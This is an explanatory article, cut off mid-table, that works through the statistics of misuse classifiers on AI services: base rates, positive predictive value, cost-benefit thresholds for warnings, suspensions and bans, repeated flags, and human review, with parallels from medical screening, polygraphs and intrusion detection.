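# Base rates and misuse screening: when flagging accounts on AI services reduces net harm

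## How AI services screen accounts, and the numbers that describe a test

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), forbid certain uses, including planning violence, writing malware and committing fraud. Users send far more text than staff could read, so the companies enforce these rules with misuse classifiers, which are programs that score a message, a conversation or an account for signs of prohibited use. A score above a chosen level is a flag. The company may then take an account action, which can be a warning, a restriction, a suspension, a ban or a report to the authorities.

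When doctors screen a population for a rare disease, nearly everyone they test is healthy, so a small error rate among healthy people can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. A company that screens all its users for misuse has the same problem, and the same few numbers describe how well its screening works.

### From a score to an account action

A typical classifier gives each item a score between 0 and 1, representing the model's confidence that the item breaks a rule. The service then chooses a threshold score for flagging items. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for people who enforce the rules of online services, explains the trade-off with a hate-speech classifier. A high threshold produces few flags, most of them correct, but misses many real cases that scored lower. Lowering the threshold catches more hate speech but also flags more innocent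 posts. A service may choose its threshold based on the rate of false alarms it will tolerate or the number of cases its reviewers can handle. It can also use two thresholds. In TSPA's example, the system automatically removes anything above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a person.

At an AI company, the score can affect a reply before anyone considers the account. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude used to detect one type of harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a classifier result can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, can stop the reply altogether. For a wrongly suspected user, those measures affect one answer. Separately, Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

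AI services usually review a flag in some way before acting on it. OpenAI finds suspect activity with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones). Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, because automated systems can detect a signal without capturing intent, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The reviewers may dismiss the case, escalate it for closer investigation or find a violation. After a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it can also ban the person's other accounts. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI also has milder measures. It considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, and reverses the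 action if the user's appeal succeeds.

The reviewer can be another AI model. On Azure OpenAI, which offers businesses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft by default has a model check a sample of the flagged material, and brings in an employee when the automated review is not confident enough in a complex case. The customer then gets an email and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. Some customers with confidential data get an exemption from human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* similarly says that a person who looks at a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. In Anthropic's scheme that person works for the customer, since many regulated firms cannot let outsiders read their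 material.

A wrong flag does not necessarily lead to a wrong ban. How many wrong flags lead to wrong actions depends on the review and on how much the reviewer adds to the classifier's output.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

A company that screens for misuse has to decide whether to judge single messages or larger patterns of activity. OpenAI points out that a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a pattern that doesn't look harmless, either within a long conversation or across a series of them. For some kinds of misuse, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. It gives the example of automated influence operations, in which each request may look acceptable and only the aggregate breaks the rules. The most sophisticated misuse also spreads over several accounts, so Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its model Claude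 Fable 5 to compare activity across time and accounts.

Microsoft's system first uses classifiers to rate the severity of harmful text or images in individual messages. It then uses those results to score the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards raise the score.

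An account may also cover more than one person. Businesses that build products on Claude use an API, which connects their software to the model. Anthropic bases its warnings to these businesses on thresholds for the whole API account. It can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing.

Readers can't interpret an error rate without knowing its unit. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages is much worse than one that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, because an ordinary account sends many messages and each could be wrongly flagged.

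### Ten million accounts

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 of them is misusing it. That makes 1,000 misusing accounts and 9,999,000 innocent ones. The service screens each account once, with a classifier that flags 90% of the misusing accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. These figures are invented, and the classifier is a good one. The outcome fits in a two-by-two table, here with the totals added:

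| | Misusing | Innocent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of the table. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of misusing accounts that the classifier flags, 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of innocent accounts that it does not flag, 9,989,001 out of 9,999,000, or 99.9%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it does flag, which is one minus the specificity, or 0.1%. The bottom row gives the base rate, also called prevalence, which is the share of all screened accounts that are misusing the service.

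Someone reviewing a flagged account needs the top row instead. Of the 10,899 flagged accounts, 900 are misusing the service, so there are roughly eleven wrong flags for every correct one. The share of flags that are correct, about 8% here, is called the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision in machine-learning papers.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. Write *p* for the base rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. An account picked at random is both misusing and flagged with probability *p* · *Se*. It is innocent and flagged with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*). The PPV is the first quantity as a share of the two together:

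PPV = *p* · *Se* / (*p* · *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*))

With the numbers above, that is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0009999), or 0.083.

A flag is still informative. Before screening, the odds that a given account was misusing the service were 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, so they become 900 to 9,999. Misuse is then much more likely than before but remains unlikely. The absence of a flag is also informative, because only about 1 unflagged account in 100,000 is misusing the service.

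Now keep the classifier exactly as it is and change the users.

| Base rate | Misusing accounts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes across the three rows, because nearly everyone is innocent in all of them. The number of correct flags grows tenfold at each step. The two numbers are equal when about 1 account in 900 is misusing the service. The same effect occurs with real medical tests. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, a paper on explaining such results to patients, includes the example of a prenatal screening test for chromosomal abnormalities. The test's PPV is 2% among young mothers, where the prevalence is as low as 1 in 1,000, and 34% in an older group, where the prevalence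 reaches 1 in 38.

A classifier therefore has no single PPV. A service can get mostly correct flags when it looks for spam, which may be common among new accounts, and mostly wrong flags when it uses an equally accurate program to look for people planning an attack. Some companies already treat users differently according to their record. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes temporarily making detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and acknowledges that the models produce both false positives and false negatives. Base rates give some reason to screen a suspect group more strictly, provided the earlier violations were real.

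The base rate is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Nobody has checked the accounts that the classifier didn't flag, and if 1 in 10,000 accounts misuses the model, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one such account on average. Ban totals are not a substitute, because they can include accounts banned for reasons other than misusing the model. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives a total of 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, but Anthropic's grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported country.

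Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only from 8% to 9%, by catching the last 100 misusing accounts, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. In practice, a service that wants fewer false positives from the same classifier raises the threshold, and so misses more misusing accounts. If the threshold needed for that rate lowered sensitivity to 60%, the service would have 600 correct flags, about 1,000 wrong ones and 400 undetected misusers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

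### Why people misread the result

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Most people who hear that a test is right 99.9% of the time commit it by assuming that a positive result is almost certainly correct. The fallacy often involves confusing the chance of a flag given misuse (90% in the example) with the chance of misuse given a flag (8%).

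People with medical training make this mistake too. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reviews research in which doctors were given the sensitivity, false-positive rate and prevalence as percentages. They worked out the PPV correctly in only about 10% of cases, and often gave the sensitivity instead. Many of the surgeons in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* also neglected base rates to some degree. In one of that study's scenarios, a patient has a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, before a scan with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. A positive scan raises that chance to only about 15%.

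Counts are easier to think with than percentages. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* notes a general consensus that people do better when the problem clearly shows how its groups are nested. In account screening, those groups are all accounts, the accounts misusing the service, and the misusing accounts that have a flag.

"Accuracy" is an especially poor guide. The classifier in the example is right about 9,989,901 of 10 million accounts, so it is 99.9% accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would catch nobody, yet it would be 99.99% accurate because it would be right about all 9,999,000 innocent accounts.

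Laboratory results can mislead in a similar way. If developers tested the same classifier on 1,000 misusing accounts and 1,000 innocent ones, they could expect 900 correct flags and one wrong one. They could truthfully report a precision of 99.9%, even though eleven out of twelve flags are wrong on the live service. Likewise, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of misuse only if someone has calibrated the scores on traffic with the real base rate.

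### From psychological tests to computer intrusions

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, raised this worry about the tests clinical psychologists used to classify patients. By their strict standard, a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than one could make from the base rates alone. The 99.9% accurate classifier fails this standard because it makes no more correct decisions than the program that flags nobody. Meehl and Rosen complained that nobody could tell whether most published tests met the standard, because the literature "virtually never reported" base rates. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they had also noticed colleagues mistaking a sign's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy.

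But their standard counts all errors equally, which limits its use here. A company may reasonably accept several mistaken reviews to stop one serious crime, and then the classifier is worth having even though it does worse on accuracy.

In 2000 Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the argument to computer security, where programs search activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 2 intrusions among 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a more realistic sensitivity of 70%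 lowers that share only to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so the PPV is around 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the share of intrusions it catches.

Axelsson expected a lone security officer to start ignoring an alarm that is wrong half the time, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in such an alarm. Reviewers who screen accounts can lose faith in flags in the same way when eleven out of twelve cases in their queue are innocent. Axelsson's example leaves out services that act on flags automatically, where a false alarm leads to action against an innocent user without anyone reviewing it first.

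*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the problem to users rather than log records. Hackers are such a small share of users that someone flagged by even a good detector may still be more likely innocent than guilty. Acting on every signal is then costly, but the detector is useless if all its signals are ignored.

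## When acting on a flag does more good than harm

A service can decide whether to act on its classifier's flags by adding up the good and harm it expects from screening one user.

### The net benefit of screening one user

Suppose for now that the service bans every account it flags. Let *b* be the harm that a ban averts when the user really is misusing the service, *c* the harm that a ban does to an innocent user, and *s* the cost of screening one account. As before, a screened account gets a correct flag with probability *p* · *Se* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*), so:

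Net benefit per screened user = *p* · *Se* · *b* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*) · *c* − *s*

The formula leaves out missed misuse because that misuse would have continued without screening too. The term *b* covers only the harm that the ban prevents, so *b* is smaller if a banned fraudster opens a new account the next day.

For the 10 million accounts in the running example, the total is 900*b* − 9,999*c* − 10,000,000*s*. Leaving *s* aside, the bans do more good than harm only if *b* is more than 9,999/900, or about 11, times *c*. In general, acting on flags pays only if

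*b*/*c* > (1 − PPV)/PPV

The right-hand side is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. It falls to 1.1 if 1 account in 1,000 is misusing the service, and to 0.11 if 1 in 100 is.

Screening costs money, so it has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile. At one cent per account, the service spends $100,000, or $111 for each misuser it catches. That is trivial if the misusers are stealing people's savings, but it may be too much if they are sending spam.

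### Tornadoes, treatments and biopsies

The idea goes back to a dispute over tornado forecasts, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. He had forecast 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and had missed another 23. His forecasts were 96.6% correct, but a critic soon pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% correct.

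The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied to Finley the same year in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which included a formula for the average profit per prediction: the total profit from correct tornado forecasts minus the total loss from false alarms, divided by the number of predictions. This is the net-benefit formula without the screening cost. By Peirce's formula, Finley's forecasts were worth having if the profit from a correct warning was more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times the loss from a false alarm. They could easily have met that standard, even though always predicting "no tornado" would have been more accurate.

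In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. Their model, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, compares the expected results of treating and not treating, and finds the probability of disease at which the two are equal. Applied to an account that is misusing the service with probability *q*, a ban gains *qb* and loses (1 − *q*)*c* on average. Those amounts are equal when

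*q* = *c*/(*b* + *c*)

Doctors call this probability the treatment threshold. It is low when delay is dangerous and treatment is mild, and high in the opposite case. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very likely, and chemotherapy, which requires near certainty. Pauker and Kassirer later added a second threshold in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor leaves the patient alone below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders another test in between.

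The treatment threshold applies to one patient or account at a time, but the PPV is an average over all flags. An account that barely qualified for a flag is less likely to be misusing the service than one with a very high score. So a service's flags can pass the break-even test as a whole even if acting on the lowest-scoring ones does net harm.

The stricter setting from the previous section shows how this can happen. Switching from it back to the original setting adds 300 correct flags and about 9,000 wrong ones, or about 30 innocent users flagged for each extra misuser. The following table gives the net benefit of both settings, ignoring screening costs and counting one wrongful ban as one unit of harm.

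| *b*/*c* | Treatment threshold | Original setting (900 correct, 9,999 wrong) | Stricter setting (600 correct, 1,000 wrong) | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 50% | −9,099 | −400 | Ban nobody |
| 5 | 17% | −5,499 | 2,000 | Stricter |
| 20 | 5% | 8,001 | 11,000 | Stricter |
| 100 | 1% | 80,001 | 59,000 | Original |

When *b* is 20 times *c*, the original setting is better than no screening, but flagging fewer people would be better still.

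Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned this kind of comparison into a graph called a decision curve, which shows the net benefit of a test at each treatment threshold, alongside that of treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, drew one for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy because of a raised blood marker. About a quarter had cancer. A man who would have the biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but no lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Using a statistical model to choose who had a biopsy beat giving everyone one at thresholds from about 10%, and beat giving no one a biopsy at thresholds up to about 90%. Vickers and colleagues thought that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was the best choice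 for nearly all of them.

The same reasoning gives a rule for setting a classifier's threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, show that the service should stop lowering it when the extra sensitivity gained per unit of extra false-positive rate drops to

((1 − *p*)/*p*) · (*c*/*b*)

If *b* is 20 times *c*, that ratio is about 500 at the running example's base rate. A change that flags another 0.01% of innocent accounts is then worthwhile only if it also catches at least another 5% of the misusers.

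Developers often pick a threshold without using *b* or *c*, commonly by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In Rousson and Zumbrunn's example, a model of deaths from heart disease, the threshold that maximised the index gave poor results for anyone whose treatment threshold was far from that threshold. The index is highest where sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise at the same pace, and by Rousson and Zumbrunn's rule that point is best only if *b*/*c* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer who maximises the index is in effect accepting 9,999 wrongful bans to stop one more misuser.

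### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US government had to make a similar choice about using lie detectors to screen staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test more accurate than the review committee thought real polygraphs could be.

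| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees per spy caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Suspicious" | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| "Friendly" | 2 | 39 | 20 |

The friendly setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The suspicious setting catches six more spies and implicates 1,559 more loyal employees, or 260 for each additional spy caught. An official who thought missing a spy was 230 times as bad as wrongly accusing an employee would therefore prefer the friendly setting to the suspicious one, and the suspicious one to no test.

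The last column, which the committee called the false positive index, is the same as the break-even ratio. The committee found that the base rate affected the index far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold. The index is about 1,000 times as high when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty as when half of the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case.

The committee rejected both settings as a means of detecting spies, but thought polygraphs might deter some people from spying, since deterrence depends on what people believe about the test. It found little scientific evidence on deterrence. It also listed harms to employees who never fail, such as anxiety and lower morale, and warned that some good candidates would not apply. Screening on an AI service could likewise discourage some misusers from trying while making innocent users afraid to ask legitimate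 questions about drugs or weapons. Both effects can occur without a flag, so the formula should count them for every screened user, as it does with *s*.

If agencies used the polygraph at all, the committee wanted a failed test to lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee. Doctors can accept an inaccurate screening test when they have a better test for the people who test positive, but the committee knew of no better test to follow the polygraph. AI services have a better test to the extent that a reviewer who reads the conversation is more accurate than the classifier.

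### A different break-even point for each action

The calculations so far assume that the service either bans an account or does nothing, but every other account action has its own values of *b* and *c*. A harsher action usually prevents more harm when the user is guilty and does more harm when the user is innocent.

In the next table the unit of harm is one unnecessary warning, and the figures are invented.

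| Action | Harm averted if guilty (*b*) | Harm done if innocent (*c*) | Better than nothing above | Better than the next milder action above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One-week suspension | 500 | 25 | 5% | 7% |
| Permanent ban | 800 | 200 | 20% | 37% |
| Ban and police report | 950 | 4,000 | 81% | 96% |

If the probability that an account is misusing the service is 3%, a warning does more good than harm and every other action does more harm than good. At 8%, the PPV in the running example, a suspension is slightly better than a warning, but a ban still does more harm than good. At 25%, a ban does more good than harm, but a suspension is still better. A ban becomes better than a suspension only above 175/475, or about 37%, because it averts 300 more units of harm if the user is misusing the service but inflicts 175 more if the user is innocent.

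The numbers depend on the kind of misuse and on who the user is. If the suspected user seems to be planning a murder, a police report may avert enormous harm, so the threshold for making one could fall well below 81%. The National Research Council observed that wrongly turning away a nuclear physicist probably does more harm to both sides than wrongly turning away a baggage screener. Similarly, a suspension may annoy a casual chatbot user but could shut down a company that built its product on the model.

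*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that automatically chooses how to respond to each suspicious account or request. It predicts how much abuse and how much trouble for legitimate users each available action would lead to, then picks the action with the best trade-off. One option is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for a program and easy for a person. It takes a legitimate user only a few seconds, so the service can use it in cases too doubtful for a block. Wilson and colleagues argue that adding such options can reduce both abuse and wrongful blocking, which a service can't do by moving a single threshold.

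They tested the system on scraping, the automated copying of users' data. Compared with hand-written rules that chose actions from classifier results, it cut the volume of abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook without worsening Meta's measures of legitimate use. The difference between the platforms was partly due to how well developed their existing rules were. Meta tracks harms to its business, such as users leaving, and these may not capture all the harm to someone who loses an account. The system had also been treating part of *c* as zero until the team noticed too much enforcement on the mobile website and added a measure of it, after which the number of users leaving fell by 68%.

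When a person seems to be asking a chatbot for help with fraud, the AI company can refuse the request or limit certain features. These are its nearest equivalents to a CAPTCHA, which would do little against a human user, and they harm an innocent user much less than losing the account would.

### When the worst misusers are the hardest to catch

The net-benefit formula uses a single *b* for all misusers, but some do far more damage than others. If the classifier is worse at detecting the most harmful ones, its sensitivity overstates how much harm it prevents.

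Harm-weighted sensitivity corrects for this. It is the share of all misuse harm that comes from the misusers the classifier flags:

*Se*ₕ = (harm from flagged misusers) / (harm from all misusers)

The formula gives the true benefit if *Se*ₕ replaces *Se* and *b* is the average harm per misuser, assuming that a ban stops all the harm its target would have done.

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 misusers in the running example are casual and 50 are skilled. A wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm, a casual misuser does 2 and a skilled one does 200. The classifier catches 885 of the casual misusers but only 15 of the skilled ones, who know how to disguise their requests.

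| | Misusers | Caught | Total harm | Harm averted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Casual | 950 | 885 | 1,900 | 1,770 |
| Skilled | 50 | 15 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 11,900 | 4,770 |

The bans cause a net loss of 5,229 units, because they avert 4,770 units of harm and inflict 9,999. Sensitivity by headcount is still 90%, but the harm-weighted sensitivity is only 40%. Using the headcount figure and the average harm per misuser, 11.9 units, would wrongly show a net benefit of 900 × 11.9 − 9,999 = 711 units, since 11.9 is above the break-even ratio of 11.

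The service could fix this by catching 27 more skilled misusers, which would raise the share of misusers it catches only from 90% to 92.7%. Catching all 65 remaining casual misusers would gain just 130 units.

The National Research Council had a similar worry about using polygraphs to catch spies. People can learn to control some of the bodily responses a polygraph measures, and the most serious security violators might be the most likely to beat the test because they have the strongest motive and the most resources. It is an open question whether the same holds for AI misuse in general. Someone running a large scam may be good at hiding but also has to send many messages, which gives the classifier more chances to catch them. If heavy misusers are easier to catch than light ones, the share of misusers caught understates the benefit. A service can check by estimating the harm done by misusers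 it discovered in other ways, such as through victims' complaints, and seeing which of them its classifier had flagged.

### Disputes over weighing the two errors

Some critics would reject the whole calculation because *b* and *c* have no common scale. The National Research Council took this view of polygraph screening. It saw no scientific basis for putting some of the costs and benefits on one numerical scale, such as morale at a laboratory and a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It therefore advised against using a formal cost-benefit analysis to make the decision. Even in medicine, the profit and loss in Peirce's formula are usually impossible to measure, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*.

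But the choice of a threshold depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*, and a rough estimate of it may be enough. Of the two settings compared earlier, the stricter one is best whenever *b* is between about 1.7 and 30 times *c*, so an employee who put the ratio at 3 and another who put it at 25 would choose the same setting. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company continually refines the rules and thresholds that trigger its automated actions and reviews. Anyone who sets such a threshold implicitly accepts some number of wrong flags for each correct one, even if they refuse to compare the harms.

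The reply is weaker where reasonable people disagree widely. The choice between the two polygraph settings depends on whether missing a spy is more than 260 times as bad as accusing a loyal employee, and nobody can show whether the right number is 100 or 500. The National Research Council thought elected officials or their appointees should make such decisions, but on AI services the companies make them.

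A more basic objection is that the two harms fall on different people. In medicine, the same patient usually faces both the risk of the disease and the risk of unnecessary treatment, but a service that bans an innocent user harms that user to protect strangers. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his ratio is read as a weight in the formula, *c* is ten times *b*, and the service should act only when it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. The running example's classifier would fall just short of that even if 1 account in 100 were misusing the service.

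A plausible principle is that nobody should punish a person on evidence that usually points to innocent people, however large the total benefit. Many people would go further and say that no benefit to others can justify punishing an innocent person. That stricter view is less plausible. Taken literally, it would rule out criminal courts, since every court sometimes convicts the innocent. A service can respect the first principle by setting a minimum probability for punitive actions and choosing among the remaining actions by net benefit. It could still refuse a request or pause an account on weaker evidence, much as a bank freezes a card after an unusual purchase without accusing the customer.

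A pause can turn into a punishment, though. The National Research Council cites a commission on FBI security, which found that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers involved were effectively suspended, some for years, and the effect on morale was devastating. A service that relies on the difference between pausing and punishing has to resolve its cases quickly.

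Rare catastrophic misuse poses the opposite problem, because *b* can be so large that almost any flag seems to justify a ban. Suppose one of the 10 million users is planning a biological attack and the classifier has the same error rates as before. It will flag about 10,000 innocent users and has a 90% chance of flagging the attacker, so the break-even ratio is about 11,000. If the attack would do as much harm as a billion wrongful bans, the case for banning everyone flagged looks overwhelming.

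The relevant *b*, however, is the harm that the ban can be expected to prevent. If a person with such a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying it out, and losing the account cuts that chance by a tenth, then *b* is 100,000 times *c* and the bans are still worthwhile. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, *b* is 10,000 times *c* and the bans are not worthwhile, but nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten.

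Mistaken flags may also do great harm, because many of the people wrongly flagged for dangerous biology would be biologists, including some who work on vaccines. The National Research Council likewise warned that driving loyal experts away from the laboratories could itself damage national security.

The case for milder actions depends less on these guesses. If the dangerous part of the conversation is the model's answer, the service can withhold the answer and leave the account open while someone investigates. Suppose this harms an innocent user a hundredth as much as a ban and hinders the attacker equally. The benefit then needs to be only about 110 times the harm of a wrongful ban, and even the more pessimistic estimate of 10,000 times is far above that.

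## Repeated messages, second reviews and appeals

The running example assumes that the service screens each account once and bans everyone it flags. A real service may score every conversation, which gives the classifier many chances to flag an innocent user. It also usually reviews a flag before banning anyone, so a wrongly flagged user may be cleared.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, rather than 0.1% of innocent accounts. Write *f* for this rate. If the errors are independent, an innocent user who has *n* conversations gets at least one flag with probability

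1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

An innocent user's chance of being flagged at least once is about 10% over 100 conversations and 63% over 1,000. If all 9,999,000 innocent users have 100 conversations each, about 950,000 of them are flagged, compared with 9,999 when the service screened each account once. Even if the service also flagged all 1,000 misusers, banning people after one flag would remove about 950 innocent users for each misuser.

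False alarms also accumulate in repeated medical screening. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* cites an estimate that European women who get ten mammograms, one every two years, have a 20% risk of at least one false alarm. For American women screened every year for ten years from age 50, the estimate is 61%.

A service can reduce the problem by waiting for several flags before it acts. If it waits for three, the chance that an innocent user reaches that number within 100 conversations falls from 10% to about 0.015%, or 1,500 users in all. OpenAI applies a similar rule to businesses that use GPT-5 through its API. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model if the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days.

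Waiting for three flags misses few persistent misusers. If the classifier flags 90% of misusing conversations, someone who has five of them gets at least three flags 99% of the time. Someone who has three gets three flags only 73% of the time, and someone who needs a single answer will almost never get that many. So the rule suits spam and fraud better than misuse in which one reply could do great damage.

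OpenAI expects that people seeking help with biological weapons would need to probe persistently for weeks or months. *ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on a model that carries out tasks online, describes running two days of traffic from the company's own testers through its enforcement process. Every active tester ended up in the high-risk review queue, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging about the process's sensitivity, but traffic from testers can't show how many innocent biologists it would also have caught.

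The count also has to allow for how much someone uses the service. Over 1,000 conversations, an innocent user's chance of three wrong flags rises back to 8%, so old flags should expire. A business that runs 100,000 conversations a month should expect about 100 wrong flags a month and would soon exceed a fixed limit. OpenAI asks businesses to attach an identifier to each of their end users so that it can block one person instead of the whole organisation.

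### Why the same people get flagged again

The three-flag rule works much less well for a chemist or a security researcher whose ordinary work resembles misuse. The classifier might wrongly flag 5% of such a person's conversations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their classifier's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult innocent sessions, and a security researcher may have sessions like that every day.

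| Innocent user | Conversations | At least one flag | At least three flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary (0.1% wrongly flagged) | 100 | 10% | 0.015% |
| Ordinary (0.1% wrongly flagged) | 1,000 | 63% | 8% |
| Specialist (5% wrongly flagged) | 100 | 99% | 88% |

The average error rate can be low even if these users are often flagged wrongly. Suppose 1% of innocent users are specialists with a 5% error rate and everyone else has a rate of about 0.05%, which keeps the average at 0.1%. About 6% of innocent users now get at least one flag within 100 conversations, instead of 10%, because half of all wrong flags go to the specialists. But about 88,000 innocent users get three or more, instead of 1,500, and all but about 200 of them are specialists. If the rule also caught all 1,000 misusers, its PPV would be 1%, whereas applying the independence formula to the average rate would give 40%.

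Wrong flags cluster like this because their causes persist. The scoring formula in *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) adds up evidence over the turns of a conversation. It flagged none of the 60 test conversations that contained a single suspicious turn, but it wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, which included role-play, fiction with authority figures and discussions of what AI can do. A novelist whose scene is wrongly flagged will probably write more scenes like it, and those could be flagged too.

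Medical tests show how strong the effect can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 1,299 patients without bowel cancer who twice took a test for hidden blood in the stool. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of them. Of those, 63 tested positive again on the second test, compared with 48 of the other 1,170. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had two false positives instead of 63.

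Rarer errors can also recur in the same person. In a study of African women at risk of HIV, *True and False Positive HIV Point of Care Test Results*, the chance of a first false positive within a year was 0.06%. Of the 51 women who had a false positive and came back for more testing, 15 had another, 11 of them at the next visit.

A service can avoid some of this by keeping a record of the flags its reviewers dismiss. Once a reviewer has established that a user is a chemist, another flag for the same kind of chemistry is weak evidence of misuse and shouldn't count as a second strike.

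A service can also train a classifier to judge the whole account instead of counting verdicts on its parts. Lim, Tae and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACK* for money laundering, where a few suspicious transfers may be hidden among many ordinary ones. They increased the number of ordinary transactions in innocent accounts, up to 128 and then to the full records. The independence formula predicts that the rate of false alerts would climb steadily, but it did not. Presumably the classifier had learned how odd the oddest transaction in an innocent account usually looks. However, most of the data was synthetic, and the experiment did not test whether the classifier treats people in unusual trades fairly.

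### Adding a second test

When a service bans only the users whose flags a reviewer upholds, it is using two tests in series. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formulas for the pair. If the two tests make their errors independently,

combined sensitivity = *Se*₁ · *Se*₂

combined false-positive rate = *FPR*₁ · *FPR*₂

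The service in the running example screens each account once. We now assume that its reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Misusing | Innocent | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
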